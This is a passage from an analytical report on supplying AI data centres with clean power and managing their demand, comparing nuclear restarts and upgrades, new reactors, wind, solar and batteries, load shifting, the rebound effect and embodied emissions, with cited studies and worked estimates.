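Crane is the former Three Mile Island unit 1, which is next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, aims to have it generating power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). Regulators found in September that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Crane also needed rights to send power into the grid, and federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from another of its plants, in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026).

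At a 90% capacity factor, the three plants would generate about 17.7 TWh a year. That is roughly half the increase in US data centres' electricity use in 2025, and Palisades' share is promised to other customers. Few more restarts are possible, because owners have at least partly dismantled most of the country's other closed reactors.

### Getting more from running reactors

Engineers can often raise a reactor's output by fitting better turbines and pumps, changing the fuel, or measuring heat more precisely so that the reactor can run closer to its safety limit. These upgrades, called uprates, add clean power without a new reactor, but they can raise each plant's output only by a limited amount.

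Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal to add 890 MW at existing plants. The US Department of Energy has also offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to help finance 1.1 GW of upgrades at eight plants (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*). The 890 MW and the 1.1 GW probably overlap, so adding them could count some capacity twice. The 890 MW would generate about 7 TWh a year, enough for 0.8 GW of constant demand.

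### New reactors, large and small

The last large reactors completed in the United States, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost around $35 billion for 2.2 GW, or $16,000 per kilowatt. China commonly builds large reactors in five to seven years at a fraction of that cost, so the delays are not inherent in the technology. But China has been building reactors continuously for decades and has experienced crews and suppliers, which the United States would have to rebuild.

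Many AI companies have instead backed small modular reactors, which usually have a capacity of 300 MW or less. A small reactor loses some economies of scale, since it still needs a control room, guards and a licence. Developers hope to offset this by mass-producing parts in factories, but nobody can confirm that saving until a company has built a series of reactors. In 2023 the developer NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled what was then the leading US project, after the expected price of its power rose from $58 to $89 per MWh.

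The IEA counts 45 GW of small reactors in conditional agreements with data-centre operators. All 45 GW would generate about 355 TWh a year, more than a third of what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Under these agreements, the buyer usually has to pay only if the developer obtains a licence, raises the money and finishes the plant. Google and Kairos Power aim for a first reactor by 2030 and 500 MW by 2035, while Amazon and X-energy aim for 5 GW by 2039. On those schedules, small reactors will supply very little of AI's electricity in 2030.

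Enhanced geothermal plants could provide steady clean power on a similar timescale. Developers drill into hot rock, fracture it and circulate water through the cracks to collect heat. Fervo Energy is building a 500 MW plant in Utah. Like small reactors, these plants benefit from customers willing to pay extra for early projects, but they also need suitable rock at a drillable depth.

### Record additions of wind and solar

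Developers are adding solar power and batteries much faster than any other source. The EIA reported in February that they planned 86 GW of new US capacity for 2026, including 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. The total for 2025 was 53 GW. *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026) reports that by the end of June they had opened 11.5 GW of solar farms and 8.2 GW of batteries, compared with 2.7 GW of fossil-fuel plants. Many projects open in December, but to meet the plan, developers would have to open almost three times as much solar in the second half of the year as in the first.

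BloombergNEF still expects record clean energy additions in the US, with 89 GW in 2026 and more in 2027, according to *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US* (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, 2026). These totals include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The solar and wind farms in the EIA's plan would generate about 131 TWh a year, as much as 15 GW of capacity running constantly.

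AI's share of this growth is hard to establish. BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) attributes the growth to both data-centre demand and tax credits, and adds that gas is competing to serve the same demand. BloombergNEF also raised its forecast for new onshore wind through 2036 by 15%, to 99.7 GW, partly because of data centres. Even if data centres accounted for the whole increase, the extra 13 GW would generate about 40 TWh a year, whereas US data centres would need about 840 TWh a year more by 2035 if their average demand grows fivefold to 120 GW, as BloombergNEF expects.

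A fall in contracts suggests that clean power will grow more slowly later in the decade. Purchases of clean power fell by 36% in 2025, according to American Clean Power Association figures reported in Particle News, even as data centres' demand grew quickly. Plants typically open a few years after their contracts are signed, so contracts can fall while construction is at a record high.

### Deadlines, permits and connections

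Part of the current boom comes from developers rushing to qualify for tax credits. Under the law Congress passed in July 2025, a wind or solar project qualifies if its developer began construction by 4 July 2026, and generally has four years to finish. A project that started later has to be running by the end of 2027. Batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants can qualify for longer. Developers therefore have a large stock of wind and solar projects they can complete by 2030, after which new ones will have to compete without the credits.

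Building a solar farm takes one to two years, but getting permission to build and connect it can take much longer. The developers of SunZia, a wind project with an 885-kilometre power line, spent about 17 years obtaining permits for the project and the line, then about three years building them. The American Clean Power Association counts around 59 GW of clean projects that are delayed by an average of 19 months because of connection queues, supply problems and regulation. It also blames federal approval freezes for some of the fall in contracts.

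High electricity prices don't necessarily overcome these obstacles. The July 2026 auction in PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29, while forecast demand for that year had risen by about 2 GW (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, *AI for AI*, 2026). *AI for AI* explains part of the problem with a model of an investor who owns power plants. Each new plant earns revenue but also lowers the market price, which reduces the income from the investor's existing plants. The investor may therefore stop building while demand is still growing.

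This argument depends on who builds the new plants. A newcomer has no revenue from existing plants to lose when prices fall, and a data-centre company gains from cheaper power. Crosier and colleagues' model also leaves out short-term problems such as outages and changes in the weather. It shows why a market dominated by existing owners might respond slowly, but doesn't measure how much of PJM's shortfall this explains.

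### Solar and batteries beside data centres

Developers can avoid some delays by building solar panels and batteries together, often behind a single grid connection. Record spending on such projects in early 2026 offset a fall in spending on standalone projects, according to BloombergNEF's *Renewable Energy Investments Show One Booming Sector* (2026). BloombergNEF has also raised its US storage forecast by 30%. Large technology companies that had shown interest in batteries at or near their sites placed firm orders in 2026, according to Martucci's *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%* (2026).

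The IEA expects operators to install 20–25 GW of batteries inside data centres by 2030, largely to smooth the sudden swings in AI servers' power use. Most of these batteries will not run a data centre overnight. A battery rated at 1 GW may hold enough energy for only a few minutes or hours at that output. But the IEA reports that one operator has signed up for the largest battery project yet by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous largest.

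A site with enough land could use solar power and batteries for most of its supply and gas for the rest. Suppose the 1 GW group of data centres gets 90% of its electricity from the sun, directly or through batteries, and 10% from simple-cycle gas turbines at 600 g per kWh. It would emit about 530,000 tonnes a year, compared with 5.3 million tonnes if the turbines supplied everything. The operator would still have to buy turbines for the full 1 GW, since they might have to supply all the electricity on a dark day.

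That arrangement is plausible in west Texas but not in the suburbs of Northern Virginia, which do not have 100 square kilometres of spare land.

### What the options cost

Construction costs for supplying 8.76 TWh a year differ by a factor of eight across the options in the table. If investors recover their money over a 20-year contract at 7% interest, as the table assumes, each $1 billion of construction adds about $11 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* gives a cost of $1.6 billion for a restart, presumably Crane's, and the table's restart figure is based on that. The other figures use rough US prices of $1,800 per kW for wind, $1,500 per kW for solar and $250 per kWh for batteries.

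| Way to generate 8.76 TWh a year | Construction cost ($ billion) | Construction cost per MWh ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting closed reactors | 2.1 | 23 |
| Onshore wind | 5.1 | 55 |
| Upgrading running reactors | 5.4 | 58 |
| Solar without storage | 6.0 | 65 |
| Solar with overnight batteries | 10.7 | 115 |
| Solar with overnight batteries, sized for December | 15.2 | 164 |
| New reactors at Vogtle's cost | 17.8 | 190 |

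The figures leave out tax credits, new power lines, fuel and maintenance. Running a US reactor costs about $30 per MWh, which makes a restart about as expensive as wind or solar power without storage. Judging a new reactor over a 20-year contract also understates its value, because it could run for 60 years. But the cheapest nuclear options are the scarcest. A company that wants much more than a few gigawatts has to choose between solar and wind, which need storage or backup, and new reactors, which nobody can deliver at scale in the United States this decade.

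### Enough clean power for the world, but not for every grid

World clean generation is growing about eleven times as fast as data centres' electricity use, measured in terawatt-hours. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* forecasts that renewables and nuclear will rise from 42% to 50% of world generation by 2030, while demand grows by more than 3.5% a year. Applied to the 28,600 TWh that the world used in 2025, this gives

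clean power in 2025 = 42% × 28,600 TWh ≈ 12,000 TWh

clean power in 2030 = 50% × 34,000 TWh ≈ 17,000 TWh.

Clean generation therefore grows by about 1,000 TWh a year, compared with about 93 TWh a year for data centres' electricity use in the IEA's central projection.

Data centres share this new clean power with all other electricity users. Total demand grows by nearly 1,100 TWh a year in the same forecast, which uses up roughly all of the new clean power. The IEA therefore expects emissions from the world's power plants to stay about the same until 2030.

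A data centre can't use clean power from a grid it isn't connected to. China builds more solar and wind capacity than the rest of the world combined, while the United States has about half of the world's data-centre capacity. Even within the United States, 40% of the solar capacity and 53% of the batteries planned for 2026 are in Texas. Most of Texas has its own grid with only weak links to the others, so a new solar farm near Dallas can supply almost no power to a data centre in Virginia.

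Grid connections are scarce in most large markets. The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in queues worldwide, including renewables, batteries and large users such as data centres. It estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW of them connect in the near term. But connecting data centres sooner can raise emissions where power comes mainly from coal. BloombergNEF warns of this in emerging markets where clean capacity does not grow alongside demand.

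Planning data centres and power plants together would reduce emissions and costs somewhat. Shao, Yu and Wong (2025), in *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers*, modelled 15 years of construction in PJM. When a single planner chose where to build both, emissions were 5.6% lower and investment costs 12.6% lower than when data centres were planned independently. In practice no single planner controls both, so these savings are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The model allowed new gas, wind, solar and storage, but no new nuclear plants.

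### The case for relying on nuclear power

Supporters of a nuclear-led supply argue that data centres need steady generation because their demand is steady. A reactor runs at night and in winter, takes up little land, and can use an old coal plant's power lines. AI companies are also unusually suitable customers for new designs because they can afford to pay above the market price for the first few reactors, which might make later ones cheaper for everyone.

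The main objection to new reactors is that they take too long to build. If 1 GW of data centres opens in 2028 and runs on gas power that emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh until a reactor is ready in 2035, it will cause about 25 million tonnes of CO2 emissions. Supporters can reply that companies have to order reactors now to have them in the 2030s, when AI may use far more electricity. That is a good reason to invest in nuclear power early, but not to delay wind and solar projects that could open sooner. The reply also assumes that costs fall as more reactors are built, which has rarely happened in the United States.

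### The case for relying on renewables

Developers can build many wind and solar farms before 2030, in small stages, and a delay at one site doesn't hold up the rest. Without storage, their electricity is also much cheaper per megawatt-hour than a new reactor's.

The cost advantage of wind and solar shrinks as a data centre uses them for more hours of the year. In the table, adding overnight batteries raises the construction cost of solar power from $65 to $115 per MWh, and adding enough panels for December raises it to $164. Even then, the site could run short during a dark week. These figures are for a site that depends on solar power alone. A site connected to a large grid can combine solar with wind, sell its summer surplus and share backup with other customers. Supplying data centres mainly with renewables therefore depends on power lines, which can take longer to approve than the wind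 and solar farms.

### The case for a mixture

Combining power sources avoids the most expensive part of each. A small amount of power that is available at any hour can replace many panels and batteries that would sit idle for most of the year. Wind and solar can supply most of the energy without the wait for new reactors.

In *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads*, Lee, Agustin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest seven-year expansion of an invented grid resembling that of Texas. By the end, data centres used 17.5% of its electricity and electrified oil refineries 4.7%. Generating capacity had to grow by 84%. In the resulting plan, solar farms came first because they were quickest to build, with batteries added and gas plants used for flexible supply. When the researchers assumed that gas plants take longer to build, investment shifted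 to wind, solar and power lines.

The result supports a mixture of power sources, though not necessarily a clean one, because the model minimised cost and gas was the cheapest source of steady power. Two of the paper's six authors work for the oil and gas company TotalEnergies. Gas turbines now take five to seven years to arrive, so the version of the model with slow gas construction may be more realistic.

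The power plants that American companies are building include a lot of gas. Kaufman and colleagues report that BloombergNEF expects up to 67.8 GW of new gas plants by 2030 and only 14.3 GW of closures. If the net increase of 53.5 GW ran at half its capacity and emitted 390 g per kWh, it would emit about 91 million tonnes a year. At 5% of capacity, as backup for wind and solar, it would emit about 9 million. Depending on how many hours they run, the same plants could therefore support a mostly clean grid or become one of the grid's largest sources of emissions.

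## Does managing AI's demand achieve more than building clean power?

Saving a kilowatt-hour in a data centre cuts emissions by as much as generating one at an additional clean plant, provided both replace the same fossil generation. Saving electricity can work sooner, because companies can change chips, software and schedules faster than developers can build and connect power plants. Clean power is likely to achieve more in the 2030s, when demand will be larger and new plants will have had time to open. So far, however, AI companies have used their efficiency gains to do more computing, and their electricity use has kept rising.

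### Four ways to manage demand

Companies can manage demand by using more efficient chips and models, moving work to other hours, moving it to other places, or doing less computing. Efficiency and less computing reduce the amount of electricity used. Changing the time or place leaves that amount about the same but changes which power plants supply it. For small changes,

change in emissions ≈ carbon intensity × change in electricity use + electricity use × change in carbon intensity.

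A data centre that draws a steady 100 MW from a grid emitting 400 g of CO2 per kWh is responsible for about 350,000 tonnes a year. Using 10% less electricity cuts emissions by 35,000 tonnes. Moving work to times and places with cleaner electricity cuts them by the same amount if it lowers the average carbon intensity of the data centre's supply by 40 g per kWh.

### How fast computing is becoming more efficient

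Efficiency gains once offset most of the growth in computing. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites figures showing that data centres' workload rose by 340% from 2015 to 2022, while their energy use rose by only 20–70%. Each unit of work therefore needed 61–73% less energy in 2022 than in 2015.

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen much faster, at least tenfold each year according to Spencer and Singh. Better chips explain only part of this. Google's fourth generation of AI chips was 2.7 times as energy-efficient as its third. Much of the rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones and from software that keeps chips in use more of the time.

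The energy efficiency of a whole data centre improves more slowly than that of a fixed task, because users move on to harder tasks. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to a model of the economy and the climate, assumes that data centres become about 7.8% more efficient each year. That is a weighted average of 1.75% and 20%, with two-thirds of the weight on the lower rate. At 7.8% a year, the energy needed for a unit of computing falls by a third in five years, which is far too little to offset a tripling of AI's electricity use.

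*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that efficiency gains from chips and data-centre buildings will shrink as both approach physical limits. Buildings are already close to the limit. If cooling and power conversion add 10% to the servers' electricity use, eliminating them would save only 9% of the total. The argument is weaker for models and software, which have produced much of the recent improvement in efficiency.

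### Does cheaper computing cancel the savings?

When efficiency makes computing cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task and the energy it needs both fall by a factor of *k*, then

new electricity use = old electricity use × *k* raised to the power (elasticity − 1).

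*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of the elasticity for rented cloud computers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for AI language models. The last column of the table applies the formula to a tenfold fall in price and energy per task.

| Market | Elasticity | Change in electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computers at spot and standard prices | about 0.5 | −68% |
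| Cloud computers, by type of machine | 0.63–0.94 | −57% to −13% |
| AI language models, short run | just above 1 | slight rise |
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | +58% |

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox has limited scope, but their estimate does not imply that efficiency saves much electricity, because at an elasticity of exactly one, extra use cancels the whole saving.

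*State of AI* (2026) reaches a different result using data on 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. It describes demand as inelastic overall, although some models became so cheap that people used many more tokens in total. Demirer and colleagues also used OpenRouter data, so the estimates seem to depend heavily on the method.

Small differences in elasticity greatly affect electricity use because prices have fallen so far. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If energy per task had fallen as much, an elasticity of 0.9 would halve electricity use and an elasticity of 1.1 would double it. Current estimates aren't precise enough to tell which case applies.

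Short-run estimates may also miss new uses that take years to develop. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that lower prices make more jobs worth doing, such as long agent tasks. But some of the growth in AI use comes from better models and would have happened without any efficiency gain, so not all of it is rebound.

An improvement that saves only electricity should cause little rebound, because electricity is a small part of the price of AI. For each gigawatt of capacity, a data centre that earns $10–12 billion a year spends about $0.5 billion of it on electricity at $60 per MWh, or roughly 5% of revenue. Halving the energy per task would reduce the price by about 2.5%. If the price elasticity of demand is one, use would rise by about 2.6%, and electricity use would still fall by 49%. Rebound is much larger when an improvement also lets the company do the same work with fewer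 chips, because chips make up much more of the cost.

The calculation assumes that the company can already get all the power it wants, but many companies can't. If a grid connection limits a site to 100 MW, chips that are twice as efficient let its owner sell twice as much computing with the same power. Efficiency would then reduce electricity use only if customers did not want the extra computing.

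### Moving work to other hours

Moving computing work to a different hour can raise or lower emissions, depending on which power plants change their output in response. Suppose a data centre moves work that uses 10 MWh out of an evening hour in which a gas turbine supplies the power and emits 600 g of CO2 per kWh. If it does the work at midday with solar power that would otherwise go to waste, it saves 6 tonnes of CO2. If it does the work overnight, using spare capacity at a coal plant that emits 900 g per kWh, emissions rise by 3 tonnes. In both cases, the power may be cheaper than in the evening.

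*Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (Knittel, Senga and Wang, 2025) examined this for three US regions due to host 82% of the country's data-centre demand in 2030. The MIT team used GenX, the model from the hourly-matching study by Ricks and co-authors. Data centres typically run at about 80% of capacity, which leaves spare servers to catch up on delayed work, so the team let them shift up to 20% of their demand by between one and 24 hours. It then compared the results with those for data centres that draw constant power.

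| Region | Wind and solar share | Emissions added by data-centre growth (million tonnes) | Largest cost saving from flexibility | Effect of flexibility on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 54% | 55 | 5% | Fall of up to 40% |
| Western states | 33% | 46 | 2% | Rise of up to 3% |
| Mid-Atlantic | 22% | 47 | 4% | Rise of up to 3% |

Flexibility reduced the cost of the power system in every case by moving demand out of expensive hours, so the region needed fewer plants that run only at peak times. It had opposite effects on emissions. Wind and solar farms became more profitable because data centres could use more of their output, but coal plants became cheaper to run because they no longer had to raise and lower their output as often.

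The effect on coal was stronger in the Mid-Atlantic region. Some coal plants closed, but the average output of the remaining ones rose from 50% to 59% of capacity. They ran at a steady 68–78% for 4,526 hours of the year, compared with 898 hours without flexibility. Once data centres had used the available wind and solar power, they moved more work into hours with cheap coal power.

In Texas, flexibility lowered emissions because the state had enough wind and solar power. Emissions were even lower than they would have been with neither data-centre growth nor flexibility. When wind and solar cost 30% more in the model, their share of generation fell to 21%, coal plants stayed open, and flexibility increased emissions by up to 5%. The effect of flexibility therefore seems to depend more on the renewable share than on anything else about Texas.

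The 40% cut is probably too high for this decade. It amounts to about 60 million tonnes, far more than data centres could save by moving a fifth of their work between existing power plants. Most of it must come from the model's new wind farms and coal plant closures, and the model sets no limit on construction by 2030. It also assumes that a single planner makes every decision with advance knowledge of the year's weather, and that moving work costs nothing. The published version, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), reaches the same overall conclusion.

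### Which signal should data centres follow?

Carbon-aware scheduling uses emissions data to decide when and where to run a job. A program that relies on the grid's average carbon intensity can increase emissions. Suppose the average is 160 g per kWh at noon and 250 g at midnight. At noon, gas plants that emit 400 g per kWh would supply any extra demand. At midnight, wind power is going to waste because some coal plants can't shut down for just a few hours, so an extra job could use that wind power instead. Moving the job from midnight to noon would add 400 g of emissions per kWh, even though the average is lower at noon.

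In *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems*, Pourahmadi describes a simulation by Gorka, Rhodes and Roald that compared four such signals. Following any of them lowered the data centres' own reported emissions, but only the locational marginal rate, the short-run marginal rate at one place on the grid, clearly reduced total emissions. Following the average rate raised total emissions by about 0.33%. Pourahmadi also warns that many data centres may shift demand to the same clean hour and exhaust the spare clean power, or follow different signals and cancel out each other's changes.

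*Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* tested marginal emissions rates on a model of the western US grid with 1,493 connection points, covering every hour of a year. Data centres in eight cities could each raise or lower their demand by up to 20%, as long as their combined use each day stayed the same. The researchers shifted demand in the ways the marginal rates predicted would reduce emissions, then simulated the whole grid again. Across four versions of the test, the simulated emissions savings were 86–92% of the predicted savings.

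A wider choice of locations increased the savings per unit of load. The eight data centres across the West saved 3.3 times as much as three in California, with 2.7 times the load. Doubling the size of every site increased the savings by only 71–79%, because larger shifts used up more of the spare clean power.

When the data centres in the MIT study shifted work according to electricity prices instead, system costs fell but emissions rose slightly. Work moved from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where coal made extra power cheap. A company that moves work only to save money may therefore increase emissions.

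The paper's percentages are more reliable than its tonnages. It reports a saving of just 3,833 tonnes over a year for eight 100 MW sites, but moving only 20 MW of demand from Denver to Seattle all year would save about 109,000 tonnes at the paper's own regional marginal emission rates. The tonnages may be in the wrong units, which would not affect the percentages.

### Choosing cleaner places

The same test also supports using marginal rates to choose sites for data centres and clean plants. When the researchers added 200 MW of clean generation at random places and hours, emissions fell by 93% of the predicted amount. Marginal rates average about 90 g per kWh in the Pacific Northwest, where hydropower often meets extra demand, and about 710 g in the inland mountain states, where coal and gas do. A data centre therefore adds less carbon in the Northwest, while a new wind farm usually saves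 more in the mountain states.

Combining the two choices reduces the clean capacity a company needs. The paper estimates that a clean plant with a steady output of 67 MW could offset the emissions of a 200 MW data centre in the Northwest, presumably if the plant opened in a more carbon-intensive region. The estimate applies to the existing grid, but if many companies chose the Northwest, they would use up its spare hydropower and other plants would have to supply the rest.

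Companies have not usually put data centres on the cleanest grids. *CATS* (2026), a paper on a scheduling simulator, uses a sample in which 31% of data centres were on grids with a carbon intensity below about 410 g per kWh and 33% were on grids above about 540 g. Two of the best-known new AI sites, Stargate in Abilene and xAI's in Memphis, were on grids at about 500 and 530 g. Better siting could therefore reduce emissions considerably, even though growth in electricity use accounts for about 97% of the increase in emissions expected under current US plans.

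Computing work can also move between existing sites. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that sending data long distances costs less than sending the electricity needed to process it. Moving work can therefore replace some new power lines, which take years to approve. It suits a training run better than a service that handles confidential records or must respond within a fraction of a second.

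### Fitting more data centres onto the grid

Flexible demand can make room for more data centres, but this may not reduce emissions. Utilities build enough plants and power lines for the few hours of highest demand, so much of this equipment has spare capacity for the rest of the year. A data centre that uses less power during those few hours can often connect without a new power plant.

The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate by Duke University researchers that US grids could accept nearly 100 GW of large new loads with minimal effects if the new users cut their annual electricity use by about 0.5%. Most of these cuts would last a few hours at a time.

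Those 100 GW would use 876 TWh a year if they ran constantly, and a 0.5% reduction would save only 4.4 TWh. If gas plants emitting 400 g per kWh supplied the rest, emissions would rise by about 349 million tonnes a year, almost a quarter of what US power plants emitted in 2025. The Duke estimate measures how much demand the grid can accept, not the emissions from meeting it.

In a later study, Duke's Ross and Ewing modelled how flexibility would affect construction over the next decade. It reduced investment in new combined-cycle gas plants by 10–50% and saved the power system $40–150 billion in most scenarios. The smaller reductions came from avoiding only the top 1% of peak hours. Moving work around the country reduced gas construction more than changing its timing did. Emissions sometimes rose at first because existing fossil plants ran more, but were generally lower in the long run because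 companies built fewer gas plants. This agrees with the MIT result that the effect depends on which plants run and which ones companies build.

A European study by Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, also found that cutting emissions requires more flexibility from data centres than avoiding peaks does. It estimates that reducing their demand in 1.5% of hours would make 4 GW of fossil-fuel and other thermal plants unnecessary by 2035 and save €500 million a year, while affecting only 0.6% of their electricity use. The emissions benefits come from a broader scenario in which operators adjust about 20% of their annual load.

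Flexible connections, which let the grid operator limit a site's supply at busy times, can reduce emissions indirectly if they keep a company from building its own gas plant. BloombergNEF reports that these connections can be ready sooner than standard ones. The benefit disappears if the company would otherwise have waited for a standard connection, because it then starts using electricity sooner.

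### How much of the work can wait?

Estimates of how much computing work companies can move range from 3% to about 30%, partly because they measure different things. Ember's *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention*, published in October 2026, estimates that only about 3% of global data-centre capacity will be able to shift its demand by 2030. About 87% will run cloud services, business software and AI inference, which Ember assumes must respond immediately. In seven of the nine markets it examined, shifting would reduce peak demand by less than 0.6%.

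Field trials show that individual sites can do more. In a British trial with National Grid, a data centre cut its load by 30% in about 30 seconds and responded to requests lasting up to ten hours, according to Enlit's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management*. It also reacted to surges in household demand at half-time in big football matches. An earlier trial in Phoenix cut power use by 25% for three hours. *AI data centres can act as grid shock absorbers, UK trial shows* (2026) describes software that slows flexible jobs while protecting urgent ones.

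The trials show that a site can cut its power use for a few hours, but not that every company would do so day after day. Ember's 3% is a cautious estimate for the whole industry. It may become too low if people use more AI agents, because a job that runs for several hours can often wait until the wind picks up. The MIT study's 20% is plausible for sites with many such jobs, but optimistic as an average for 2030.

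Ember found that switching to on-site generators during emergencies would relieve the grid more than moving work would. EcoPortal's *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026) reports Ember's estimate that, at two planned Texas campuses with a combined capacity of 5.6 GW, moving work would free 0.55 GW at the peak and on-site power up to 2.7 GW. If the generators were simple-cycle gas turbines, they would emit about 160,000 tonnes in 100 hours of use but about 14 million if run all year, so they would add little carbon only if their owners kept them as backup.

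Flexibility appeals to companies mainly because it gets them connected sooner. A data centre that earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt makes about $1,100–1,400 for each MWh it uses. Losing 0.5% of a year's work would cost $50–60 million per gigawatt, while opening a year earlier would bring in billions. The financial reward for lower emissions alone is much smaller. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies and utilities are still looking for common operating rules.

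### Doing less computing

Reducing computing always saves electricity, but the cost depends on which work stops. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh, a company that gave up computing of average value would lose about $2,900–3,400 in revenue for each tonne of CO2 avoided. An additional solar farm costs about $65 to build for each MWh it generates, or roughly $160 per tonne avoided on the same grid, even if its electricity were worth nothing.

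That comparison overstates the loss from cutting the least valuable work. People sometimes send an easy question to a reasoning model whose answer uses about 14 times as much energy as a short chat answer. Companies also run agent tasks whose results nobody uses. No published data show how much AI computing has so little value, so the potential saving is unknown.

### The two strategies in 2030

The projections by Xie and colleagues make it possible to compare demand cuts with cleaner power. On their net-zero path, AI data centres emit 30% less in 2030 than under current policies, while using the same 250 TWh. Cutting electricity use by the same proportion everywhere would have the same effect:

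20.4 million tonnes ÷ 275 g per kWh ≈ 74 TWh.

| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity (TWh) | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 250 | 275 | 68.7 |
| 30% less electricity | 176 | 275 | 48.3 |
| Net-zero grid path | 250 | 193 | 48.3 |
| Both | 176 | 193 | 34.0 |

Doing both avoids 34.7 million tonnes of emissions, not 40.8 million, because each kilowatt-hour saved avoids less on a cleaner grid. A saved kilowatt-hour avoids about 554 g at Poland's average carbon intensity but only 25 g with the low-carbon supply used in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026).

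A cleaner grid avoids more emissions when demand is high. Reducing carbon intensity by 82 g per kWh saves 20.4 million tonnes when demand is 250 TWh. It would save about 38 million tonnes at the 465 TWh that Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use in 2030.

These calculations use average emission rates, and the actual effect of saving electricity in 2030 could be larger. At the 500–600 g per kWh implied by Carter and colleagues' results for the United States, saving 74 TWh there would reduce emissions by 37–44 million tonnes. Additional clean power that replaced the same fossil generation would reduce emissions by the same amount.

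Cutting demand also reduces emissions where a cleaner grid can't help, such as at sites that burn their own gas. Saving a kilowatt-hour from a simple-cycle turbine avoids about 600 g, whichever of the three paths the grid follows. Connecting the site to a cleaner grid would save less per kilowatt-hour, but could do so across the site's whole load.

Cleaning the grid would cut emissions from far more than AI. The 250 TWh is about 0.7% of the electricity the world is likely to use in 2030, and the net-zero path would also reduce emissions from most of the rest. That path would cost far more than making AI 30% more efficient, but dividing its whole cost by the tonnes saved at data centres would be misleading.

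### This decade and the next

Before 2030, slower growth in electricity use could reduce emissions more quickly than new plants that developers have yet to start. Canary Media reports that connecting a new power plant to the grid usually takes four or five years. Even with a saving of 74 TWh, AI's electricity use would roughly triple between 2024 and 2030, growing by about 21% a year instead of 28%.

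AI's demand is hard to manage because each company gains from using more power. Dizikes (2026), in *How data centers can better manage energy use*, reports Knittel's view that technology companies won't offer flexibility alone but would accept it if all their competitors had to. Companies have even less reason to give up computing alone. Without a binding limit or a shortage of customers, they are likely to use much of any power they save for more AI.

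Generating 74 TWh a year from solar power would take about 34 GW of panels. American developers planned 43.4 GW for 2026 alone, so that much is feasible, but only farms that would not otherwise be built would count. Solar farms also generate only during the day, while a more efficient data centre saves electricity at all hours.

If grids get cleaner in the 2030s, each kilowatt-hour saved will avoid less carbon. Carter and colleagues' results imply a carbon intensity of 170–400 g per kWh in 2035. At that intensity, saving 74 TWh would avoid 13–30 million tonnes, down from 37–44 million in 2030. BloombergNEF expects data centres' electricity use to quadruple by 2035. Cutting carbon intensity by 100 g per kWh would avoid about 49 million tonnes a year at data centres' 2025 level of use, but 194 million at four times that level.

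Clean power also has a larger effect in the long run because the carbon intensity of electricity can fall almost to zero. If AI's electricity use kept growing by 28% a year, growth would cancel a one-time 30% cut in emissions in about a year and a half, whether the cut came from saving electricity or from cleaner supply. On a grid that emits almost nothing, the same growth would add few operating emissions. The plants that could make such a grid possible in the early 2030s need permits, contracts and grid connections now, so waiting for demand management to work first would delay them.

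## What footprint remains when the electricity is clean, and can recycling reduce it?

When a data centre runs on clean electricity, most of its remaining carbon footprint comes from making its chips, servers, cooling and power equipment, and buildings. These embodied emissions can be a few per cent of the total on an average grid and almost half on a very clean one. Recycling old servers, waste heat, spent nuclear fuel or worn-out clean-energy equipment has some benefit, but none of these options saves nearly as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as replacing gas power with wind.

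### Where embodied emissions come from

Chip factories use large amounts of electricity, very pure chemicals and fluorinated gases. Some of these gases warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of CO2. NVIDIA estimates that making one HGX B200, a board with eight AI chips, emits 2,274 kg of CO2-equivalent. Memory accounts for 49% of this, processors and other integrated circuits for 28%, and cooling parts for 12%. The estimate leaves out the rest of the server.

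Each new generation of AI cards tends to have a larger manufacturing footprint. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, modelled 174 NVIDIA cards released between 2013 and 2024:

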